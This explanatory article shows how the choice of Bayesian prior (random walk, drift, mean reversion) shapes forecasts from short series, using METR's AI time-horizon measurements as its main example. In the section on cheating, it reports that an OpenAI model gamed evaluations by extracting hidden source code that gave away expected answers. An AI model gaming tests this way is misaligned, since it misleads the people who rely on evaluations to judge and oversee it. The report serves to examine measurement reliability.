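# Extrapolating trends from few data points: how the choice of Bayesian prior affects forecasts of level and of rate

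## What a trend forecast assumes

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity from its own past values. A forecaster estimates how fast the quantity has grown and projects that growth forward. Economists do this with national output and epidemiologists with case counts. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) do it with the computing power used to train AI models and with the length of the tasks those models can complete. The method is most reliable when the record is long, but often the series has only a few noisy points, which are consistent with many different futures.

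A few data points can fit many different futures, so a forecaster needs other assumptions to judge which are more likely. In Bayesian statistics, which expresses uncertainty as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, these assumptions are expressed in the prior, the probabilities that the forecaster gives to the possible paths of a series before using the data. One common prior lets the growth rate drift without limit, while another pulls it back towards a long-run value. Two forecasters who differ only in this choice can agree closely about next year's value and still disagree about how fast the series is growing and when it will reach a level far from today's.

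### Three points, many curves

Suppose a quantity is 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. Because it doubles every year, a log scale is convenient, since equal distances on it represent equal multiplications. With logarithms to base 2, one unit on the scale is one doubling, and the three measurements become 0, 1 and 2. The *level* of the series at a date is its value on this scale. The *rate* is the change in level per unit of time over a stated window, here one doubling a year. The *doubling time* is the inverse of the rate, so a series that grows by two doublings a year has a doubling time of six months.

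Exponential growth at a constant rate r means that the quantity after t years is its starting value times 2 to the power rt. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

level after t years = starting level + r × t,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope r. Anyone can therefore read a growth rate off a logged graph with a ruler. *The logarithm transformation*, a page of forecasting notes hosted by Duke University, does this for auto sales: their natural logarithm climbs from about 1.5 to about 4.0 over 25 years, or 0.1 a year, which is growth of roughly 10 percent a year. One doubling is 0.693 on the natural-log scale, so the same slope is 0.14 doublings a year and the doubling time is about seven years.

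The line level = t, which gives the obvious forecast for the three-point series, is one of infinitely many curves that pass exactly through all three points. For any number c, the curve level = t + c × t(t − 1)(t − 2) also passes through them, because the added term is zero in years 0, 1 and 2. Here are three of these curves.

| Curve | Level, year 3 | Level, year 4 | Rate from year 3 to year 4 | Quantity, year 4 |
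|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 1.9 | 37 |
| c = 0 (straight line) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 16 |
| c = −0.05 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 7 |

Up to year 2, both bent curves differ from the straight line by less than 1.5 percent of the quantity. By year 4, the highest forecast is more than five times the lowest, and growth has nearly stopped in one of the three forecasts. Measurement error makes even more curves plausible, because a curve no longer has to pass exactly through the points.

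Roberts, Osborne and colleagues (2012), in *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference*, give a similar demonstration with flexible curves fitted to three points at 0, 1 and 2. The curves fit the points almost identically but spread widely beyond the last one, so they work with a probability distribution over curves instead of a single best curve. They add that the curves at the edges of the distribution bend more than those in the middle, and that Bayesian inference weighs how well a curve fits against how complicated it is. This favours the straight line in the table, but since all the curves fit the three points perfectly, it does so only through the forecaster's prior preference for gentle curves.

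### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The effect of a prior is easiest to see if we assume that the series has one constant rate and that only its value is unknown. We also assume that each measurement has a normally distributed (bell-shaped) error with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so a typical reading is off by a factor of about 1.4. The numbers here illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts.

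The best-fitting slope through the three points is 1.0 doublings a year. Its variance is the variance of one measurement, 0.25, divided by the sum of the squared distances of the dates from their mean, which is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. That gives a variance of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.35. Suppose the forecaster's prior, the expectation held before seeing the data, was a rate of about 0.4 doublings a year with a standard deviation of 0.25, based on experience with similar quantities.

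The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability of the observed data if that rate were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate rate by its likelihood, then scales the results so that they sum to one. These scaled values are the *posterior*, the probabilities of the rates given the data. The following example shows the multiplication for three candidate rates, with the prior and the likelihood each expressed as a fraction of its peak value.

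| Rate (doublings a year) | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The posterior peaks at a rate of 0.6, a compromise between the rate the forecaster expected and the rate that fits the data best. The expected rate fits the data poorly, and the forecaster considered the best-fitting rate very improbable before seeing the data.

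With normal distributions there is a shortcut. The *precision* of an estimate is the inverse of its variance, and the posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and the data's estimate, each weighted by its precision. The prior's precision is 1/0.0625 = 16 and the data's is 1/0.125 = 8, so

posterior mean = (16 × 0.4 + 8 × 1.0) / (16 + 8) = 0.6.

The precisions add up to 24, so the posterior standard deviation is about 0.2. The data alone would give a doubling time of 12 months, and the posterior mean gives 20 months.

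The prior has two thirds of the weight in this example, mostly because three points carry so little information about a slope. With yearly measurements, its share would be 89 percent for two points, 29 percent for five, and under 5 percent for ten, so with ten points two forecasters with quite different priors would nearly agree. Much of this drop comes from the longer time span rather than the number of points. Ten measurements spaced evenly over the original two years would still leave the prior with about half the weight.

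All of this assumes that the rate is constant. If it changes from year to year, old measurements are a poorer guide to the current rate, and adding more of them no longer reduces the prior's influence in the same way. The forecaster then also needs an assumption about how the rate changes.

### Wandering and returning

A *random walk* is a process that changes by independent random steps and has no tendency to return to a particular value. *Modeling Trends*, a chapter in a regression textbook with actuarial examples, introduces it through a dice game. A player starts with $100, pays $7 for each roll of two dice and receives their sum in dollars. The first five rolls are 10, 9, 7, 5 and 7, so the player's capital goes to $103, $105, $105, $103 and $103. Because nothing draws the capital back towards $100, gains from a lucky streak are not expected to reverse, and the best forecast of future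 capital in a fair game is the current amount.

After 50 rolls, the player in the chapter has $93. The chapter's forecast for roll 60 extends the average change so far, a loss of 14 cents a roll, to give $91.60, with a 95 percent interval from about $74 to $109. This constant average step is called the *drift* of the walk. Two fair dice average exactly 7, so the true drift is zero and the average loss of 14 cents is due to chance. Someone who knew the dice were fair would have forecast $93. The difference is small here, but it shows how prior knowledge can correct an apparent trend, even in a fairly long record.

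*Mean reversion* is the tendency of a process to return to a long-run value by closing a fixed fraction of the gap per unit of time. For example, a heated room stays at 20°C until somebody leaves a door open and it drops to 16°C. If the room then recovers half of the gap every ten minutes, it is at 18°C after ten minutes and 19°C after twenty. Later disturbances die away in the same way, so a forecast for this evening can ignore what happened this morning.

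In trend forecasting, both ideas matter most when applied to the growth rate. Suppose a series grew by one doubling a year for a long time, then by one and a half doublings in the latest year. If the rate follows a random walk without drift, the best guess for every future year is one and a half doublings, with uncertainty that grows over time. If the rate reverts to its old average, the extra half-doubling fades. A short record is rarely enough to distinguish the two, because a single fast year is quite ordinary under either.

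### The prior inside a straight line

A forecaster who distrusts priors still uses one when fitting a straight line to the logged points by least squares and extending it. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of a forecasting textbook, explains that using a trend of this kind means implicitly assuming that its slope will never change. In Bayesian terms, the forecaster treats every constant rate as equally probable beforehand and gives zero probability to every path on which the rate varies. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by the likelihood, so no later data can raise the probability of those paths above zero.

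The textbook's example is the annual number of international visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. One model has a fixed straight line with temporary deviations around it. In the second, random shocks accumulate on top of a drift, as in the dice game. Both estimate growth at 0.17 million visitors a year, so their central forecasts rise at much the same pace, but the second model has much wider prediction intervals. The textbook calls the second model safer, especially for long horizons. That seems right as a default, though its intervals are wider than necessary if the trend really is steady.

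The two models also start their forecasts from different points. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, observes that a regression line is anchored at the centre of the data, while a random walk with drift starts from the last observed value. If the latest measurement is half a doubling above the fitted line, the regression forecast leaves out the excess as noise, while the random-walk forecast includes it in every future value.

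A close fit to past data is not much protection against a bad forecast. *Modeling Trends* fits a quadratic curve to 502 daily values of the Hong Kong dollar's exchange rate against the US dollar, and the curve accounts for 86 percent of the variation. The last fitted value is about 7.82. Extended another 502 trading days, the same equation gives 8.26, a rise of about 24 times the standard deviation of the original series, even though Hong Kong pegs its currency to the US dollar. The chapter later favors a random walk for this series.

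*Deterministic versus stochastic trends*, an article from Utrecht University, discusses statistical tests for telling fixed trends from accumulating ones. Each test checks for one specific kind of instability, so a series that passes may still be unstable in other respects. The article also notes that the two kinds of trend can look alike in the short run but behave quite differently later, and it advises treating any fitted trend as a description of only the period the data cover. Three data points, or even ten, provide very little information for such a test.

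### What the forecast is for

People use trend forecasts to estimate the level of a series at a given date, its rate of change over a window (such as the number of doublings between year 3 and year 4), or the date on which it will cross a threshold. The choice of prior affects some of these estimates more than others.

Converting forecasts of the level from the log scale to ordinary units needs some care, because the uncertainty around an extrapolated line grows linearly on the log scale and therefore exponentially in ordinary units (Cook, 2025, *Trying to fit exponential data*). In the three-point series, with errors of half a doubling and no prior on the rate except that it is constant, the standard error of the line is 1.1 doublings in year 4, or a factor of about 2 either way, and 3.2 doublings in year 10, or a factor of about 9.

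A rate needs a stated time window, because any path that bends has different rates over different windows. For example, the upper curve in the first table grows by 1.3 doublings from year 2 to year 3 and by 1.9 from year 3 to year 4.

The date when a trend reaches a threshold depends on both level and rate. At a constant rate, the wait is the distance to the threshold in doublings divided by the rate in doublings per year. A threshold ten doublings away is 10 years off at the rate of 1.0 estimated from the data alone, almost 17 years off at the posterior mean of 0.6, and 25 years off at the 0.4 that the forecaster first expected. The wait grows without bound as the rate approaches zero, and some paths never reach the threshold. In the table, the straight line reaches a quantity of 16 in year 4 and the upper curve reaches it about seven months sooner, but the lower curve peaks at around 7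 and then declines. Because the wait can be very long or infinite, a median date is a safer summary than an average one.

*Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, a set of lecture notes, uses the example of COVID-19, whose case counts doubled roughly every four and a half days early in the pandemic. A straight line on the log scale, extended at that pace from a few hundred cases, reached the entire world population within four months. If the starting point is 300 cases, that takes about 25 doublings, and a doubling time of nine days would have moved the date to more than seven months away. Growth slowed, and four months later most people had not caught the virus. According to the notes, however, the same straight line fitted British case numbers well from late February to mid-March, and much better than a forecast of the same number of new cases each day.

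## Preparing a short series: scale, choice of points and measurement error

Health agencies publish case counts daily, so a forecaster of an epidemic soon has dozens of points, but measurements of AI capability come only a few times a year. The best-known series comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. The length of a task is the time it takes a skilled human.

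METR (2026) published a revised table of horizons in January, based on an enlarged set of tasks. Five models from the table form a short series with wide intervals and a gap of almost two years after the first point. OpenAI made GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic made the Claude models.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% interval | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 | 1.8 |
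| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 | 8.3 |

The level here is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes. It rises by 6.5 doublings in 2.7 years. A least-squares line through the five points has a slope of 2.4 doublings a year, which is equivalent to a doubling time of about five months.

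A sixth model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February 2026 with a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, which is a level of 9.5. This figure is not quite comparable with the other five, because it includes a correction that METR made in March 2026 and that is missing from the January figures. The correction fixed a mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models by varying amounts, and it lowered them by up to 20 percent. If it took the full 20 percent off Opus 4.5, the step between the two Claude models would be 1.5 doublings instead of 1.2.

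### How METR estimates a horizon

The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a second of human work to more than 20 hours. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

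probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method does not use release dates to fit the curves, so it does not assume exponential growth.

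The curves can be very shallow, so a small error in the success rate can become a large error in the horizon. Opus 4.6 has a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. With that slope, a success rate of 55 percent instead of 50 percent on 12-hour tasks would move the horizon to about 17 hours.

Running the model more often on the same tasks does not make its estimated horizon much more precise. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one AI attempted the same task repeatedly, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases. The standard curve would predict about 60 percent if the attempts were independent. The precision of a horizon depends mainly on the number of different tasks with lengths near it. METR's January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and professionals had completed only five of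 them under timed conditions.

### Which models to include

METR's January table gives three doubling times, which differ in where the data start.

| Data from | Doubling time (days) | Doublings a year | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 4.1 | 17 times |

The first figure includes older estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. Over two years, the slowest of these rates would multiply the horizon by 13 and the fastest by about 300.

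The start date works like a prior on how the rate changes. If you fit a straight line from 2019, you assume that the rate has been constant since then. Starting in 2024 instead gives every earlier model zero weight. Intermediate choices, such as giving older points less weight, are reasonable, but fitting a straight line with a cut-off date rules them out.

A later start also makes the slope less certain, because the points cover a shorter time. The intervals in the example series extend about one doubling either way, so the standard deviation is about half a doubling. With independent errors of that size, the slope through all five points is 2.4 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.24. Without GPT-4, it is 3.0, with a standard error of 0.87. The apparent speed-up of 0.6 is smaller than the standard error of the second slope. METR's fits are more precise because they use more models.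 Their 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for data from 2023 onward, but METR gives no interval for data from 2024 onward. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, recalls that the first suggestion of a faster trend in 2024 rested on six data points. A forecaster who looks at the graph before choosing the start date is also likely to choose the place where the bend looks sharpest, and the standard error does not account for this.

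METR fits its trend only to models that were at the frontier when they came out, 11 of the 14 in the January table. This makes sense for a forecast of the best available model, since a small, cheap model released late would otherwise pull the line down. But keeping only record-setters favours models whose measurements came out too high. Suppose that five equally capable models come out in one year, and that each measurement has an independent error of half a doubling. The highest of the five will on average be 0.58 doublings too high. A year with a single release has no such bias, so if releases become more frequent, the measured frontier rises faster than the true one. A record that is too high can also hide later progress until a model beats it. Part of the error is common to all models and does not affect which of them ranks highest, so the real bias is probably smaller than in this example.

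Release dates add another distortion, because companies finish models before they release them. A constant delay shifts the whole series in time without changing its slope, but a change in the delay changes the slope. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart, and the rate between them is 1.9 doublings a year. If Anthropic held its model back a month longer than OpenAI did, the rate based on completion dates would be 2.7 doublings a year.

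Some models are missing from the series. METR posts new results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which warns readers not to treat it as a complete record and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon.

### What the vertical axis measures

Whether a series accelerates depends on its scale. Take a level that rises steadily through 0, 1, 2 and 3. Squaring the values gives 0, 1, 4 and 9, which accelerates, and taking square roots gives 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7, which slows down. The order of the points is the same every time. In general, if g is an increasing function that stretches the scale and y is the original level, then

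apparent acceleration = g″(y) × (rate of y)² + g′(y) × (acceleration of y).

Even when y grows at a constant rate, the first term remains, and its sign depends only on whether the transformation to the new scale is convex or concave.

This matters for AI because capability has no known natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that any claim about how fast AI is improving needs an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each extra degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. He thinks no measure of AI capability has such a scale. A higher score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks, is usually evidence that one model is better than another, but weak evidence of how much better.

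The objection is weaker against a forecast of the horizon itself. "The horizon will double twice next year" is a claim about minutes of human work, which later measurements can confirm or refute. Lewis's point applies when somebody reads the same forecast as a claim about capability in general. The objection also affects the choice of prior, because a prior that favours steady growth on a log scale implies acceleration in minutes, and a forecaster who expects steady growth on some other scale will draw a different curve through the same points. Checking more than one measure therefore helps. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used four capability metrics to test whether progress had accelerated.

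METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human, so each tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can only rise, shared by all the AIs, and estimated each task's difficulty from the successes and failures of every AI that tried it. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

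To check the result, they repeatedly fitted the curves to four fifths of the 79 task families and predicted the rest. Both of their statistical models were more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the curves for the strongest AIs were nearly the same.

The flat stretch can make steady progress look like a burst. Suppose that each doubling of the horizon normally takes half a year, but that doublings between 2 and 30 minutes need only a quarter of the usual improvement. A series of models that improves steadily would then gain two doublings a year below 2 minutes, eight a year between 2 and 30 minutes, and two a year after that. A forecaster who measured the rate between 2 and 30 minutes would predict far too much growth.

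This affects METR's published horizons less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability directly, on a scale where one unit changes the odds of success by a fixed factor. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's log horizons, with an R² of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its horizons track ability closely even where their values in minutes are doubtful, as with GPT-4's 3.5 minutes. The rates in the example series are thus easier to defend as rates of improvement on this set of tasks than as rates of growth in human time, at least for the years before 2025. The set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between length and difficulty could become flat or steep again there.

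### How wrong a single horizon can be

In a March 2026 note, METR examined how much its results depend on the choices behind them. The largest source of uncertainty is which tasks are in the set. METR estimates this uncertainty by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

The mistake METR corrected that month was a leftover penalty in the fitting procedure. Such penalties, called *regularization*, are used to keep estimates from becoming extreme. METR's fit maximised a multiple of the log-likelihood minus β², which discouraged steep curves. In Bayesian terms, this is the same as finding the most probable β under a normal prior centred on zero. A β of zero would mean that an AI succeeds equally often on short and long tasks, which nobody at METR believed. The shallower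 curves raised the 50 percent horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the unintended prior made the latest level too high and growth look faster.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on the measure, gives the horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12.0 after. The long trend barely changed, and Poleg reports on his site Old/New that METR's fitted doubling times for a later set of 26 models are about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

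The shape of the success curve matters about as much. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a human only a few minutes, and these failures make METR's curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Across the reasonable alternative curves that METR tried, the model's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

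Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15 percent of the set, reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The horizons of most other models changed by 5 to 10 percent. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate and takes the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

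Task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 percent of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the long end of the range. One correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain. METR found no substantial effect on the 50 percent horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

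### Shared and separate errors

Most of these alternatives lower the newest horizons and leave the old ones roughly where they were, and this is the worst pattern for anyone estimating a recent rate. To see why, write each measured level as the true level plus a shared error c, the same for every model, plus a separate error e for that model. The measured rate between two models released T years apart is then

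true rate + (e₂ − e₁) / T.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor changes the level but not the rate. METR's choice of average is an example. In a January 2026 METR note on the limits of the measure, Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic instead of the geometric mean of human times would raise the averages by about 25 percent. If that made every horizon 25 percent longer, the levels would rise by about a third of a doubling. At an unchanged rate of 2.4 doublings a year, the forecast date for any threshold would come about seven weeks earlier.

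Separate errors do not cancel, and dividing by a short T magnifies them. The table applies both kinds of error to the example series with Opus 4.6 as its last point. For the separate error, it uses the figure of 7 hours 38 minutes from METR's noise correction. The table is meant only to illustrate the arithmetic, not to show which horizon is right.

| Case | Level, February 2026 | Rate since GPT-4 | Rate since GPT-5 |
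|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons as published | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Every horizon 25 percent longer | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Only Opus 4.6 shortened, to 7 h 38 min | 8.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The change to one model lowers the rate measured over three years by a tenth and the rate measured over six months by more than a third.

The two kinds of error usually occur together. If the errors of two models each have standard deviation s and correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the rate between them is s × √(2(1 − ρ)) / T. If s is half a doubling and the errors are uncorrelated, the rate of 1.9 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 has a standard error of 2.4. A correlation of one half reduces this to 1.7, but the rate is still almost unknown. Kwa notes that the performance of different models is correlated, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. He says only that the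 error bars become "a bit smaller", so the correlation is presumably well below one.

A forecaster who treats the published intervals as independent will therefore overstate the uncertainty about the rate and understate the chance that all the levels are wrong in the same direction.

An error that affects only long tasks is shared by all models but still distorts the rate, because only the newer models have horizons long enough for it to matter. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that most of the longer tasks lack human times, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. If every task of more than three hours were really a third shorter than METR's figure, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would fall by about a third and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would stay near 60 minutes, so the rate between them would drop from 3.8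 to 3.2 doublings a year. Kwa expects errors of this kind to have little effect on the long-run doubling time, since the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

The change of task set in January 2026 shows how large such effects can be. With new tasks and a slightly different selection of models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 35 percent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Together, these revisions widened the gap between the two estimates by about 1.3 doublings, although the models' abilities had not changed.

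### Cheating and the end of the scale

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Discarding them gives an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data left. Counting them as successes gives an estimate of more than 270 hours.

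The lowest and highest figures come from the same runs but differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about two years of growth at the rate of the example series. The three figures imply rates of slightly below zero, 6.6 and more than 11 doublings a year between the release of Opus 4.6 and METR's report. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible use of prior knowledge when the data are so weak. But a forecaster who picks 11.3 hours because it fits the trend, and then adds it to the series as a new observation, counts the trend twice.

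The current tasks also limit how long a horizon METR can measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. A Bayesian forecast can still include such a measurement by treating 16 hours as a lower bound. The likelihood of a path is then the probability that the model's horizon exceeds 16 hours on that path. This rules out very slow growth but cannot distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200.

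METR followed with a larger revision in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the AI models designed were useful. Longer tasks make it possible to measure stronger models, but they also change what the vertical axis measures. A forecaster therefore needs several models measured on both sets of tasks before joining the new horizons to the old ones. Otherwise, a difference between the sets will look like a change in the rate.

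## Random-walk and mean-reverting priors, and the forecasts they give

After choosing a scale, a set of points and an error for each, a forecaster still has to choose a prior for how the true level moves between measurements and after the last one. The level can follow a random walk, with or without drift, or fluctuate around a fixed straight line. The growth rate can also change, either as a random walk or with a pull towards a long-run value. These five priors underlie most standard methods for extending a trend.

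Let x be the latest level and h the time from the latest data point to the forecast date. Suppose for now that the measurements are exact, so the forecaster knows x.

### A level that wanders without drift

The simplest prior makes the level a random walk:

next level = current level + e,

where e is a random shock with mean zero and variance s², independent of all earlier shocks. As in the game with fair dice, the expected level at every future date is the current one, x, so the central forecast is a horizontal line. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the level after h steps has variance s²h and standard deviation s√h. Nau calls this the "square root of time" rule. A forecast four steps ahead has an interval twice as wide as a forecast one step ahead.

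Nau's example is the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009. The daily changes had a standard deviation of 0.00775 and an average too small to distinguish from zero. The last rate was 1.418, so the central forecast for 20 trading days later is also 1.418, with a 95 percent interval from 1.350 to 1.486. When he estimates the standard deviation only from data since January 2008, the interval widens to 1.306 to 1.530, but the central forecast stays the same because it depends only on the latest value.

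A random-walk prior without drift suits a series whose past growth doesn't help predict its future growth. Market prices roughly fit this description, since traders act on any predictable rise until it disappears. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, give coal as another example. Its inflation-adjusted price fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, which is consistent with a random walk without drift. AI time horizons doubled six or seven times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, but this prior implies that, on average, they will stay at the latest model's level. It is still useful there as a benchmark that a better forecast should beat.

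Measurement error changes the central forecast. Scott (2017), in *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package*, describes two extremes. If the true level never moves and all the variation is error, the best forecast is the average of all the points. If there is no error, the best forecast is the latest point. In between, the best forecast comes from exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which a point's weight shrinks exponentially with its age. Old points lose weight faster when the random steps are large compared with the errors.

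### A level that wanders around a constant drift

Adding a constant average step d gives a random walk with drift:

next level = current level + d + e.

The forecaster does not know d and estimates it as the average of the n observed steps. When one adds up the steps, the intermediate levels cancel, so the estimate is

d̂ = (latest level − first level) / n.

The central forecast is the straight line x + d̂h. Its slope depends only on the first and last levels, so Nau warns that the estimate is very sensitive to where the data start.

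To find the variance of the forecast error, compare the forecast with what happens. After h steps the true level is x + dh plus the sum of h new shocks, so

error = h(d − d̂) + sum of h future shocks.

The future shocks have a total variance of s²h. The estimate d̂ equals d plus the average of n past shocks, so its variance is s²/n, and multiplying the drift error by h multiplies its variance by h². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

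error variance = s²h + s²h²/n = s²(h + h²/n).

The term s²h comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The term s²h²/n comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two are equal when h = n, that is, when the forecast covers as many steps as the data. The following table, which is only illustrative, shows this for four observed yearly steps with a standard deviation of half a doubling.

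| Years ahead | Variance from shocks | Variance from unknown drift | Standard deviation (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.4 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 3.5 |

A Bayesian who considers all values of d equally likely beforehand gets exactly the same result, because the posterior for d is normal with mean d̂ and variance s²/n. Prior knowledge about the drift narrows the forecast. If the prior for d has variance v, the posterior variance of the drift falls from s²/n to 1/(1/v + n/s²), and the forecaster multiplies this variance by h².

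This assumes that s² is known. Farmer and Lafond show that when the forecaster estimates it from the same n steps, the error follows a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal. The expected squared error, in units of the estimated step variance, is larger by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − 3). With five steps the expected squared error doubles, and with three or fewer it is infinite.

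For unevenly spaced points, the formula still holds if s² is the variance per year and the length of the record in years replaces n. So extra models released within the same period help to estimate s² but do not reduce the uncertainty about the drift. Even a long record can leave the drift uncertain. In Nau's data on the S&P 500 share index, the logarithm of the index rose by an average of 0.57 percent a month over almost 60 years, and the monthly changes had a standard deviation of 4.2 percent. The standard error of the average is 0.16 percent a month, more than a quarter of the estimate.

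Under this prior, progress has one average pace and surprises are permanent. An unexpected breakthrough raises every later level by the same amount but does not affect how fast the series grows afterwards. Farmer and Lafond's data on 53 technologies cast some doubt on this. The squared forecast errors were about twice as large as independent steps would imply. Farmer and Lafond could match them by letting neighbouring steps correlate positively, so that a fast year tends to follow another fast year. Part of this correlation may arise because averaging prices over a year makes the yearly changes correlate. But if some of it is real, changes in the pace of progress last for a while.

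### A straight line with mean-reverting deviations

Suppose instead that the series has a fixed path and only departs from it temporarily:

level at time t = a + bt + u(t).

Here a + bt is a straight line, and the deviation u reverts to zero at speed k, so that after a time h the share exp(−kh) of it is left. If the latest level is u above the line, the central forecast is

a + b(t + h) + u exp(−kh),

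which returns to the line. To get there, a series that is ahead must grow more slowly than the line. For example, take a line that rises by two doublings a year, a latest level half a doubling above it, and a k of 0.69 a year, which halves the deviation every year. The expected gain is 1.75 doublings in the first year and 1.875 in the second. None of the other four priors predicts that unusually fast progress will lead to slower progress than normal.

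This is a strong assumption about technology. It would make sense if a company had released a model early and the next one were due on the old schedule, or if the latest measurement were temporarily too high. It makes less sense for an invention that would still be there the following year.

The uncertainty around the line is bounded. A shock that arrives v years before the forecast date shrinks to exp(−kv) of its size by then, so its variance shrinks to exp(−2kv). If shocks add variance s² a year, adding up their remains over the whole period gives

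variance of the deviation = s²(1 − exp(−2kh)) / (2k),

which settles at s²/(2k). This is the full uncertainty only if the forecaster knows the line. An estimated slope adds h² times its own variance, and over a long horizon this term becomes the largest, just as in the random walk with drift.

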